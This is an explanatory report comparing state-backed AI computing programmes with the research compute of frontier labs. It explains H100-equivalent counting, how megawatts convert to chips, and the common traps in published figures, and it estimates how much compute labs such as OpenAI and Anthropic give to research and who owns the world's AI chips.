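# State-backed AI computing programmes compared with frontier labs' research compute

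## What a state-backed compute programme is, and how compute is counted

In a state-backed compute programme, a government body, a state-owned company or a publicly financed venture buys or controls the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Such programmes exist in the Gulf, Europe, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, the United States and China, and some order chips in numbers that only technology companies ordered a few years ago. They raise the question of whether anyone outside a frontier lab could, with state backing, get as much compute (processing capacity) as the lab gives its own researchers. Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, namely OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI.

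Research compute, which labs use to run experiments and train new models, helps set the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI hardware, calls growth in this compute a crucial ingredient in improving AI capabilities. Someone with an amount comparable to a lab's could attempt frontier research independently or rerun the lab's experiments to check its claims, though they would still need the staff and the data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, roughly half of them for research.

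### Who holds the chips

Governments often call their programmes "sovereign", a term with more than one meaning. A footnote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives two senses: the computers are located in the country, or they are both located there and owned by a company or group within it. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) instead defines sovereign AI as the ability to govern important AI systems under national law, with enough autonomy over data, compute, models and safety controls. This ability comes in degrees, from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign providers.

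A state said to "hold" chips may have one or more of five roles. The funder pays for the chips, the owner has legal title, the host is the country where they are located, the operator runs them day to day, and the tenant has a contract to use them. A ministry that buys a computer for its own laboratory fills all five roles, but they are usually split. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) catalogued 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, using public information up to the third quarter of 2024. Foreign governments or companies had a part in 537 of them. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but 48% by investment value, and 56% by value among projects with a reported AI use. The American share could be higher, because Richardson and colleagues found no named operator for about half the projects. They used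 investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity because most projects do not publish chip counts.

The operator's nationality affects which countries can claim jurisdiction over a data centre. The host country can claim it because the data centre is on its soil. The operator's home country can also claim it because states may assert authority over their own companies abroad. Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to answer government requests for data, wherever the data is stored. Which claim prevails in practice depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and treaties.

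Most state-backed programmes follow one of three arrangements:

- **A campus let to tenants.** A state-owned or state-linked company builds the site and lets capacity to AI companies on long contracts, as at Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi. The landlord collects rent and the tenant decides what the chips compute.
- **A public machine shared by application.** A government pays for a supercomputer, a public institute runs it, and researchers apply for time. Germany's Jupiter is one of these. In the dataset of Richardson and colleagues, nearly all the projects described as supercomputers were public or public-private.
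- **A site co-financed with companies.** Public money covers part of the cost, companies cover the rest, and a contract divides the use. The European Union plans "AI gigafactories" of about 100,000 advanced chips each on this model.

The size of a public machine is a poor guide to how much computing any one user gets. Institutes allot time in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is the use of one AI chip for one hour. A machine with 10,000 chips running without interruption provides 87.6 million GPU-hours a year. A research group awarded one million GPU-hours has the equivalent of about 114 chips running all year, while a frontier lab can use tens of thousands of chips for a single job.

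When a campus is let to tenants, the same chips can be counted twice. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company that owns them, whereas its estimates of chip use count them under the lab that rents them. Both methods are reasonable, but they give very different totals for OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use. If a state-owned company lets a hall of chips to OpenAI, those chips are both state property and part of OpenAI's compute, but they don't add to the compute available to the state's own researchers.

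### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in speed that a count of them means little by itself. The usual common unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which converts any set of chips into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same speed on paper:

**H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit rate ÷ 1,979 teraFLOP/s)**

A teraFLOP/s is a trillion arithmetic operations per second. A petaFLOP/s is a thousand teraFLOP/s, and an exaFLOP/s is a million. "Peak" means the maximum on the manufacturer's data sheet. "8-bit" refers to the length of the numbers. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second. "Dense" means the chip carries out every multiplication. Many chips also have a "sparse" mode that skips some of the zeros in the data, and manufacturers like to quote the sparse rate because it is twice the dense one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for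 data centres uses the dense 8-bit rate because, as far as Epoch's researchers know, most frontier training runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers without sparsity. It uses the 16-bit rate for chips that have no 8-bit mode.

The H100e count for a hypothetical purchase of 10,000 current Nvidia chips depends heavily on which chip "current" means. By January 2026 the B300, from the Blackwell Ultra generation, brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). NVIDIA lists a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips at 720 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, assuming sparsity, which is 10,000 teraFLOP/s per chip, or 5,000 dense. Dividing by the H100's dense figure of 1,979 gives 2.53, so 10,000 of these chips come to about 25,300 H100e.

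The next generation, Rubin, is now ramping up to full production. NVIDIA lists its dense 8-bit rate as 17,500 teraFLOP/s, 8.84 times the H100's, so 10,000 Rubin chips would count as about 88,400 H100e. A planned national site in Japan, which NVIDIA is developing with Noetra, is to have 27,500 Rubin chips, or about 243,000 H100e.

Chip names can also lead to miscounts. A "GB200" is strictly a module with two Blackwell chips, and a "GB200 NVL72" is a rack of 36 modules, or 72 chips. Epoch AI has found that a trade report of 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" normally refers to 50,000 single chips. A reader who counted each one as a two-chip module would double the total.

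The H100e unit measures arithmetic and ignores memory and networking. According to NVIDIA's specifications, a Rubin chip can do 8.8 times the 8-bit arithmetic of an H100 but moves data to and from its memory only 5.7 times as fast. Work limited by memory speed will therefore gain less than the H100e figure suggests. The measure seems about right for training. One Rubin chip counts for 3.5 times as many H100e as a chip from the previous generation, Blackwell, and NVIDIA projects that training a very large model in the same time would take a quarter as many Rubin chips as Blackwell chips.

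### From megawatts to H100e

Many announcements give an amount of electricity instead of a chip count. Converting one to the other requires knowing how much power the site must supply per chip, which is well over twice what the chip itself draws. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Including its share of the server's other parts, such as processors, memory and fans, brings this to 1,275 watts. Networking and other computing equipment bring it to about 1,453 watts, the value in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). This last figure is IT power, the electricity available to the computers themselves. Facility power also includes cooling and other overheads. To estimate it, Epoch AI by default multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest data-centre companies, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for everyone else. One H100 therefore needs between about 1,740 and 2,030 watts of facility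 power.

To get from IT power to H100e, divide by the IT power per chip and multiply by the chip's H100e value:

| Chip | H100e per chip | IT power per chip | H100e per megawatt | H100e in 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 1,453 W | 688 | 68,800 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 2.53 | 2,090 W | 1,210 | 121,000 |
| Rubin | 8.84 | about 2,500 W | about 3,540 | about 354,000 |

The ratio rises because chip speed has grown faster than power draw. A Blackwell chip needs 44% more power than an H100 and does 2.5 times the arithmetic. A Rubin chip needs about 20% more power than a Blackwell and does 3.5 times the arithmetic. The Rubin row is the least certain because it relies on NVIDIA's statement that 40,000 chips fit in a 100-megawatt site built to NVIDIA's design. If those 100 megawatts include cooling, the ratio per megawatt of IT power is higher.

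Real fleets mix chips from different generations and makers, which deliver different amounts of compute per megawatt. Epoch AI estimates about 945 H100e per megawatt for the mix of Nvidia chips that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and 754 for Amazon's Trainium2 chip. The ratio also changes over time. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in each of the last two years, while its compute in H100e quadrupled.

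IT power is easily confused with facility power, which includes overhead. If a government announces a "100-megawatt" site with Blackwell chips and means IT power, the site has room for 121,000 H100e. If it means facility power, and that is 1.4 times IT power, the site has room for about 86,000. The 99 large sites that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power in total. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so a site's electricity use is a poor guide to how many chips it holds.

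When nobody has published a data centre's chips or power, researchers count the cooling units and fans in satellite images, work out how much heat the equipment can remove, and infer the IT power from that. They then guess the chip type from the owner and the opening date. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the IT power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. But the method can fail badly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first applied its cooling-tower model to air-cooled condensers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

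### Three traps in published figures

The TOP500, the best-known ranking of computers, comes out twice a year and ranks machines by their speed on Linpack, a test that uses 64-bit arithmetic. This suits physics and climate simulations but is far more precise than AI training needs. China's LineShine took first place in June 2026 (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026) and still held it in November. It scored 2.198 exaFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic (Sun Yat-sen University, *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that it runs entirely on conventional processors, without the graphics chips that AI developers use. Experts cited in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) thought the result might show more about Beijing's wish for self-sufficiency than about its standing in AI.

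A TOP500 ranking cannot be converted into H100e without knowing which chips the machine uses, because chips with the same 8-bit speed can have very different 64-bit speeds. Nvidia's GB200 rack and newer GB300 rack have the same 8-bit speed, so they are equal in H100e, but Nvidia rates the GB200 rack at 2,880 teraFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic and the GB300 rack at 100. At those rated speeds, matching LineShine's score would take about 760 GB200 racks (139,000 H100e) or 22,000 GB300 racks (4 million H100e).

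The term "AI exaflops" in a press release does not specify how many bits each number has or whether the rate assumes sparsity. Ten thousand Blackwell chips in GB200 racks can be rated at 200 exaflops in 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity, 100 in 4-bit without it, 50 in dense 8-bit or 25 in dense 16-bit. All four figures are correct, but only the dense 8-bit figure of 50 can go into the formula above. Research papers also differ in their units, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives performance in 16-bit operations. The number 1,979 also appears on NVIDIA's H100 data sheet as the chip's 16-bit rate with sparsity, so a careless division can look right but be off by a factor of two.

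Finally, capacity can be running, under construction or only announced. A site is running when its chips are installed and switched on, and under construction when builders are on the ground. Before that, it is only announced. Many sites open building by building, so they are in two of these states at once. The Amazon campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, was the largest running site that Epoch AI tracked in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, and it should reach 1,925 in 2028. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has the largest planned capacity, at 2,263 megawatts, also for 2028. Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely, which is a stricter test than most governments apply to their own announcements.

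Even chips that have arrived may not be in use. Epoch AI assumes that chips start operating 1.5 to 6 months after they are sold. Because fleets grow so fast, the chips not yet running are a large fraction of the total. Epoch estimates that only about 69% of Google's chips were running at the end of 2025.

The same growth makes dates as important as units. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a rate that amounts to roughly sixfold in two years. Comparing a state campus due in 2028 with what a lab had in 2025 would therefore make the state programme look misleadingly large. A fair comparison measures both in H100e and sets a state's running chips beside a lab's running chips at the same date, and the state's plans for 2028 beside the lab's plans for 2028.

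## How much compute frontier labs give to their own research

No frontier lab publishes a count of the chips its researchers use. Outsiders estimate it by multiplying two numbers:

**research allocation = all the compute a lab uses × the share it spends on experiments and training**

The rest of a lab's compute goes to inference, or running finished models, mostly to answer users. Epoch AI has estimated the total compute for all five frontier labs at the end of 2025, but the evidence on the research share is good enough to calculate research compute only for OpenAI and Anthropic. In December 2025, OpenAI's research allocation came to about 870,000 H100e and Anthropic's to about 720,000. Both are probably at least three times as large now.

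### Total compute at the end of 2025

Epoch AI published these estimates in September 2026:

| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (median, H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | OpenAI's own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips, minus other uses |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
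| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips, minus other uses |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Chip counts at two sites |

The current version of the model has a slightly higher median for SpaceXAI, 635,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000.

Each figure comes from a Monte Carlo model. The researchers give every uncertain input a range of plausible values. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the lab's total, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and the interval contains 90% of the results. The interval accounts only for the uncertainties the researchers included, so it may be too narrow.

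OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed its power capacity over several years: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the last figure to H100e in three steps:

1. **Adjust the power figure.** OpenAI seems to round to the nearest 0.1 gigawatt, so the true value could be 50 megawatts higher or lower. The model assumes a 90% chance that OpenAI means IT power and a 10% chance that it means facility power, which would have to come down by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. After a further allowance for errors in OpenAI's own number, the median is 1,950 megawatts of IT power.
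2. **Work out which chips use the power.** OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts of several years. The model therefore assumes that the chips it added each year matched what Nvidia had been selling shortly before. If Nvidia had sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip, 60 of every 100 new megawatts would go to the 1,500-watt chip.
3. **Convert to H100e.** The model converts each chip type's megawatts to H100e in the usual way and adds up the results.

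OpenAI's spending provides a separate check on the power-based estimates. The company reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud compute in 2025, which implies about 1.64 million H100e at the prices of the time, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 H100e and power implies 384,000. Epoch AI relies on power because estimating the size of the fleet on a given day from a year's spending takes more assumptions.

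The evidence for Anthropic's total is weaker. In an investor memo, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Because OpenAI may have been biased about a competitor, Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It assumes that about half of this power ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, at 754 H100e per megawatt, and that the rest ran Nvidia chips and Google's own AI chips (TPUs), at about 977. The average is 865 H100e per megawatt, and multiplying by 1,377 megawatts gives 1.19 million H100e. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the total only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

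Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, only 42% of OpenAI's bill, although the memo gave it about three quarters of OpenAI's power. The spending figure may understate the size of Anthropic's fleet because the company added most of its chips late in the year, and its accounts support this. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025. If the $6.8 billion is right, about two thirds of the year's spending came in the second half.

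Anthropic's 2026 accounts are also consistent with a fleet of more than a million H100e. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute in the first half of the year. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first. At $1.20 to $1.50 per H100e-hour, the price range that Epoch AI assumes for Meta's long contracts in 2025, $3.3 billion a quarter would rent between 1.0 and 1.3 million H100e. The chips installed at individual sites are further evidence of a fleet this size. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at the end of 2025. A site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably also uses held about 200,000 H100e more, and Anthropic rents many Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere.

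SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has the narrowest interval because most of its chips were at two sites near Memphis, Tennessee, and its parent company SpaceX has disclosed a good deal about them. Colossus 1 had 230,000 chips, equal to 276,000 H100e. The first phase of Colossus 2 had 110,000 faster chips, equal to 278,000 H100e. The main uncertainty is whether any of the next 110,000 chips were already running on 31 December, and Epoch AI puts the chance of that at one in three. Chips at smaller sites and in rented data centres add about 61,000 H100e.

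### Google and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs share their parent companies' chips with other businesses, and neither parent publishes how it divides them. For Google, Epoch AI starts from about 3.42 million H100e of running chips. Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, the division that sells computing to other companies. Part of that half still counts as DeepMind's, because Cloud also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI's median guesses are that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

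**0.50 × 35% + 0.50 × 57% = 46% of Google's running chips, or about 1.58 million H100e**

The two guesses have ranges of 20–60% and 40–80%, which is the main reason why DeepMind's interval is so wide.

The accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, give a rough idea of how much of DeepMind's compute goes to research. Alphabet reports a spending category called "Alphabet-level activities", which consists mostly of shared AI research and development. It came to $16.76 billion in 2025, close to the $19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development, of which about $8 billion went on compute. Google probably gets more compute per dollar than OpenAI, because it designs its own chips and pays no cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI puts Google's cost at under $1 per H100e-hour. If half of the $16.76 billion went on compute, DeepMind's researchers would have had about a million H100e,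 though Epoch AI thinks half may be too high.

The research firm SemiAnalysis has a higher estimate, attributing about 40% of Google's compute, or nearly 1.4 million H100e, to training at DeepMind. This is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's statement. Cloud takes half of the compute, so a 40% share for training would leave only 10% for consumer Gemini, advertising, search and everything else. DeepMind may well have had the largest research allocation of any lab in 2025, but the evidence isn't enough to establish this.

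Meta had about 1.72 million H100e running at the end of 2025. It used a large share of them for recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements shown on Facebook and Instagram. Early in 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. Later that year it hired leading AI researchers at great expense, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab got between 33% and 80% of the chips, with a median of about half, and says this is rough. Chips that Meta rented from other companies add about 91,000 H100e to the median estimate.

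### The share that goes to research

OpenAI spent about $8 billion of its $16.3 billion compute bill on research and training in 2025, or roughly half. The share was about 70% in 2024, based on the reference site Longterm Wiki's summary of an Epoch AI analysis, which put OpenAI's compute spending at about $5 billion for research and development and $2 billion for inference. The share fell as the number of users grew, but the fleet grew so fast that research compute still roughly tripled, from about 275,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 870,000 a year later.

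For Anthropic, Epoch AI uses projections for 2025 that The Information reported in December of that year. They put spending on model training at $4.1 billion and revenue at $4.5 billion, with a gross margin of 40%. That margin implies that serving customers cost the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. The research share is then $4.1 billion out of $6.8 billion, or 60%. Second-hand reports of accounts often leave it unclear what a category contains, and some of the $2.7 billion may have paid for things other than chips. If so, the research share was a little higher.

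According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, most of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. If Anthropic used everything else for research, the research share was above two thirds.

This is surprising for a company whose revenue had grown 14-fold in a year. The explanation seems to be that serving customers became much cheaper relative to what they paid. A third of the compute bill is about $3 billion, and revenue for the half-year was $16.3 billion, so Anthropic spent less than 19 cents on inference per dollar of revenue, compared with about 60 cents in 2025. The categories in the two sets of accounts may not match exactly, but total compute costs also fell relative to revenue. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates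 that they fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026.

Developers with few paying customers devote an even larger share of their compute to research. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that published accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026, spent far less than the frontier labs. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, research accounted for 79% of MiniMax's compute spending in the first nine months of 2025 and 95% of Z.ai's in the first half of that year.

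Cloud companies also run the labs' models for their own customers. Anthropic pays for the chips used for this, so its compute total includes them, and they made up roughly 10% of it in 2025. Microsoft paid for the chips it used to run OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's total probably leaves them out. Including them could raise that total by as much as 25% and lower the research share to 40%. The amount of research compute, measured in H100e, would stay the same because all the additional chips do inference.

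### Research allocations in H100e

Multiplying the totals by the shares gives the allocations for December 2025:

- **OpenAI:** 1.743 million × 50% = about 870,000 H100e, with a range of 560,000 to 1.2 million.
- **Anthropic:** 1.190 million × 60% = about 720,000 H100e, with a range of 460,000 to 1.1 million.

The ranges combine Epoch AI's 90% intervals with an error of five percentage points either way in the share. The low end uses the lowest value for both numbers, and the high end uses the highest. Both extremes are unlikely, so the ranges are somewhat wider than 90% intervals.

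The calculation assumes that research's share of a lab's compute spending over the year equals its share of the lab's chips in December. If a lab gave its researchers the newest chips, which do more arithmetic per dollar, their share of the compute would be larger than their share of the spending. A lab can also move chips between research and inference when demand changes, so the split on a given day may differ from the year's average.

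DeepMind's allocation was probably on the order of a million H100e. Nobody has published how much of their compute Meta Superintelligence Labs or SpaceXAI give to research. If each gave half, that would be about 500,000 H100e for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 320,000 for SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI's actual share could be well above half, because it probably spent less on inference than on research in 2024.

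### Experiments and final training runs

A final training run is the long job that produces a model for release. Before starting one, researchers train many other models, most of them smaller, to compare designs, data and training methods. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, and that other labs follow the same pattern.

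The few training runs whose size is public are small compared with the labs' total chip fleets. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s in 2024, and its largest disclosed run of 2025, for the unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI division had the equivalent of about 248,000 H100s at the end of 2024. A run the size of Behemoth's would have used 13% of that, and less than 4% of OpenAI's research allocation at the end of 2025. A lab with the equivalent of a million H100s could train dozens of models on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time.

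Matching a lab therefore takes much more than a computer big enough to train one large model. A public institute with 32,000 H100s could repeat Meta's largest disclosed run of 2025. But it would have no chips left for the experiments that show how to set up such a run, so it would have to use someone else's method or guess.

Research also involves a growing amount of inference. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, which are AI models that write and run software with little supervision, was doubling roughly every month in October 2026. Because these agents use inference to do research, a lab could reasonably record their cost under either heading. If this spending keeps growing, a lab could be using much more compute for research than it records as research.

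### The yardstick at the end of 2026

All these figures are a year old, and both labs have expanded quickly since. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put the company's compute bill for 2026 at $50 billion in court testimony, about three times as much as in 2025. A dollar also buys more compute each year, so its compute should grow somewhat faster than its spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which suggests about four times as many H100e as a year earlier.

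Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year over several years, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent about $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $5.6 billion in the second and nearly $10 billion in the third.

Growth of three to four times during 2026 gives these estimates:

| Lab | Total, December 2025 | Research, December 2025 | Total, end of 2026 | Research, end of 2026 |
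|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 0.87 million (0.56–1.2 million) | 5.2–7.0 million | about 3 million (1.5–4.8 million) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million H100e | 0.72 million (0.46–1.1 million) | 3.6–4.8 million | about 2.5 million (1.3–4.6 million) |

The 2026 totals are the medians multiplied by the growth, while the research ranges also include the uncertainty about the 2025 totals. The ranges for OpenAI use a research share of 40% to 55%, because the share was falling and no figure for 2026 is public. Those for Anthropic use a share of half to two thirds, in line with its filing. The central estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5, and possibly by a factor of 2.

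State programmes are often due to open in 2027 or 2028, and the labs will have much more compute by then. OpenAI expects its capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts of IT power at the end of the year, OpenAI would be adding about 6.5 gigawatts that year. Its total would reach about 14 million H100e if all the new capacity used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or about 29 million if it all used the newer Rubin chips. If half of the compute went to research, the allocation would be between about 7 and 15 million H100e.

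### Prices and rented chips

The spending figures for 2026 need more caution than those for 2025 because chip prices have become uneven. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% that year, and some labs are paying far more than the usual rate. Google is renting 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026. If these are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, they equal about 280,000 H100e, and Google is paying about $4.50 per H100e-hour. That is at least three times the $1.20 to $1.50 that Epoch AI assumed for Meta's long contracts a year earlier.

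Anthropic also rents compute from SpaceX. In May 2026 it agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100e, and an undisclosed part of Colossus 2. Further deals followed, and Forlini values the series at up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

Estimates of Anthropic's fleet depend heavily on these prices. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $40 billion at an annual rate, enough to rent 3.0 to 3.8 million H100e at $1.20 to $1.50 per H100e-hour. But if $15 billion of that went to SpaceX for little more than Colossus 1, the rest would be enough for only 1.9 to 2.4 million, and the total including Colossus 1 would be 2.2 to 2.7 million. Fourfold annual growth from 1.19 million would put the fleet at about 2.8 million in the middle of the quarter, so the estimates in the table are plausible but may be somewhat high for Anthropic.

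Long-term commitments are even less useful for counting chips. By Forlini's count, Anthropic has committed $542 billion to $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure, while Downing reports $800 billion in chip contracts. Some of the agreements run for as long as 20 years, and no one knows what a chip will cost or how fast it will be by then.

Chips rented between labs can also be counted twice. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at its two Colossus sites in mid-2026. Leasing out Colossus 1 left about 1.1 million for its own lab, SpaceXAI, and the Google contract takes away another 280,000. SpaceXAI would then have about 820,000, minus whatever part of Colossus 2 Anthropic uses and the chips SpaceX rents to the start-up Reflection AI. New chips will make up for some of this, since Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027. Google both rents chips from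 SpaceX and rents out its own to Anthropic, and it has signed a $10 billion cloud contract with Meta.

Epoch AI has to subtract rented chips from the owner's lab to count them only under the lab that uses them. It can do this only when the size of the contract is public, and the size of Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 is not public. A lab's allocation can also change within months. SpaceX owned more chips in autumn 2026 than in the spring, but its own researchers may have had fewer to use.

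## Who owns the world's AI chips, and where states rank

Epoch AI's median estimates of the compute used by the five frontier labs in December 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100e, probably less than half of the AI compute running in the world. A handful of technology companies own most of the world's AI chips, whether or not a lab uses them. Governments and public institutions probably own between 1% and 3%, despite the large programmes that governments have announced.

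### Owners at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and that the five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of it, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that was in its own TPUs.

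| Owner | H100e bought by end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | 12% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | about 6.9 million | 34% |
| Chinese companies (legal purchases) | just over 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | about 3.3 million | 17% |

Two of these rows come from subtraction. The figure for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle is the hyperscalers' 71% minus Google's and Meta's shares, and the last row is what remains of the 20 million after the other rows.

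The table has no separate row for states. Most government-owned chips are in the last row, with those owned by smaller cloud companies, ordinary businesses, universities and national laboratories. The Chinese row covers companies based in China, some of them state-owned, and is not an estimate of what the Chinese government owns.

### How Epoch AI traces chips to owners

No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer sold, mainly from revenue and average prices, and then divides them among the buyers. Most of the sales estimates in its *AI Chip Sales* could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia, because it has disclosed total shipments of its main chips, and least reliable for Amazon's Trainium.

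Some chips are easy to assign to an owner. Through 2025, Google owned all the TPUs and Amazon all the Trainium chips, and Epoch AI assigns everything Huawei made to Chinese companies. Nvidia's chips, about two thirds of the world total, are harder to assign because they have many buyers. Nvidia regularly tells investors that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, but it doesn't give each customer's share.

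Epoch AI estimates each hyperscaler's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue by starting with financial analysts' estimates and checking them against the company's capital spending. Analysts had put Meta's share at about 11% in 2024. If it had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia hardware would have been a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than in 2024, even though Meta was spending heavily on AI, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. Its other estimates for 2025 are 21% for Microsoft, about 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7–8% for Oracle.

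A company's share of the revenue is not quite its share of the chips, because hyperscalers pay 5–10% less for servers than smaller cloud companies do. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, they receive more chips per dollar than the average buyer by a factor of:

**(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)**

When *h* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.1, this equals 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. The model therefore gives hyperscalers 3–6% more chips than their revenue shares imply.

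CoreWeave, the largest of the specialist AI cloud companies ("neoclouds"), is publicly traded and reported 850 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI infers from this that CoreWeave has about 520,000 chips, or 852,000 H100e, including some not yet installed in a data centre.

### What the data miss

States fall within the remainder, the "Other" category, so an error that hardly affects Google's total can badly distort any estimate of states' holdings. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that, until April 2026, the model did not subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from this category. The omission inflated the category by about 1 million H100e, more than CoreWeave's entire fleet.

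Smuggling also makes the remainder uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in violation of American export controls, mostly through server makers and small Asian cloud companies. Subtracting those chips from the last row of the table would leave everyone else with between 1.7 and 3.0 million H100e instead of 3.3 million.

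The sales data cover only chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. They leave out the hundreds of thousands of chips that Meta has designed and installed for its own use, so the hyperscalers' true share is a little higher. They also don't account for retired chips, but sales have grown so fast that old chips make up little of the total.

When a technology company and outside investors own a data centre together, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts the whole data centre under the technology company. A sovereign wealth fund with a stake in it would therefore not appear in the data.

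### Who uses the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear among the owners because they rent nearly all their chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's came mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's mainly from Amazon and Google.

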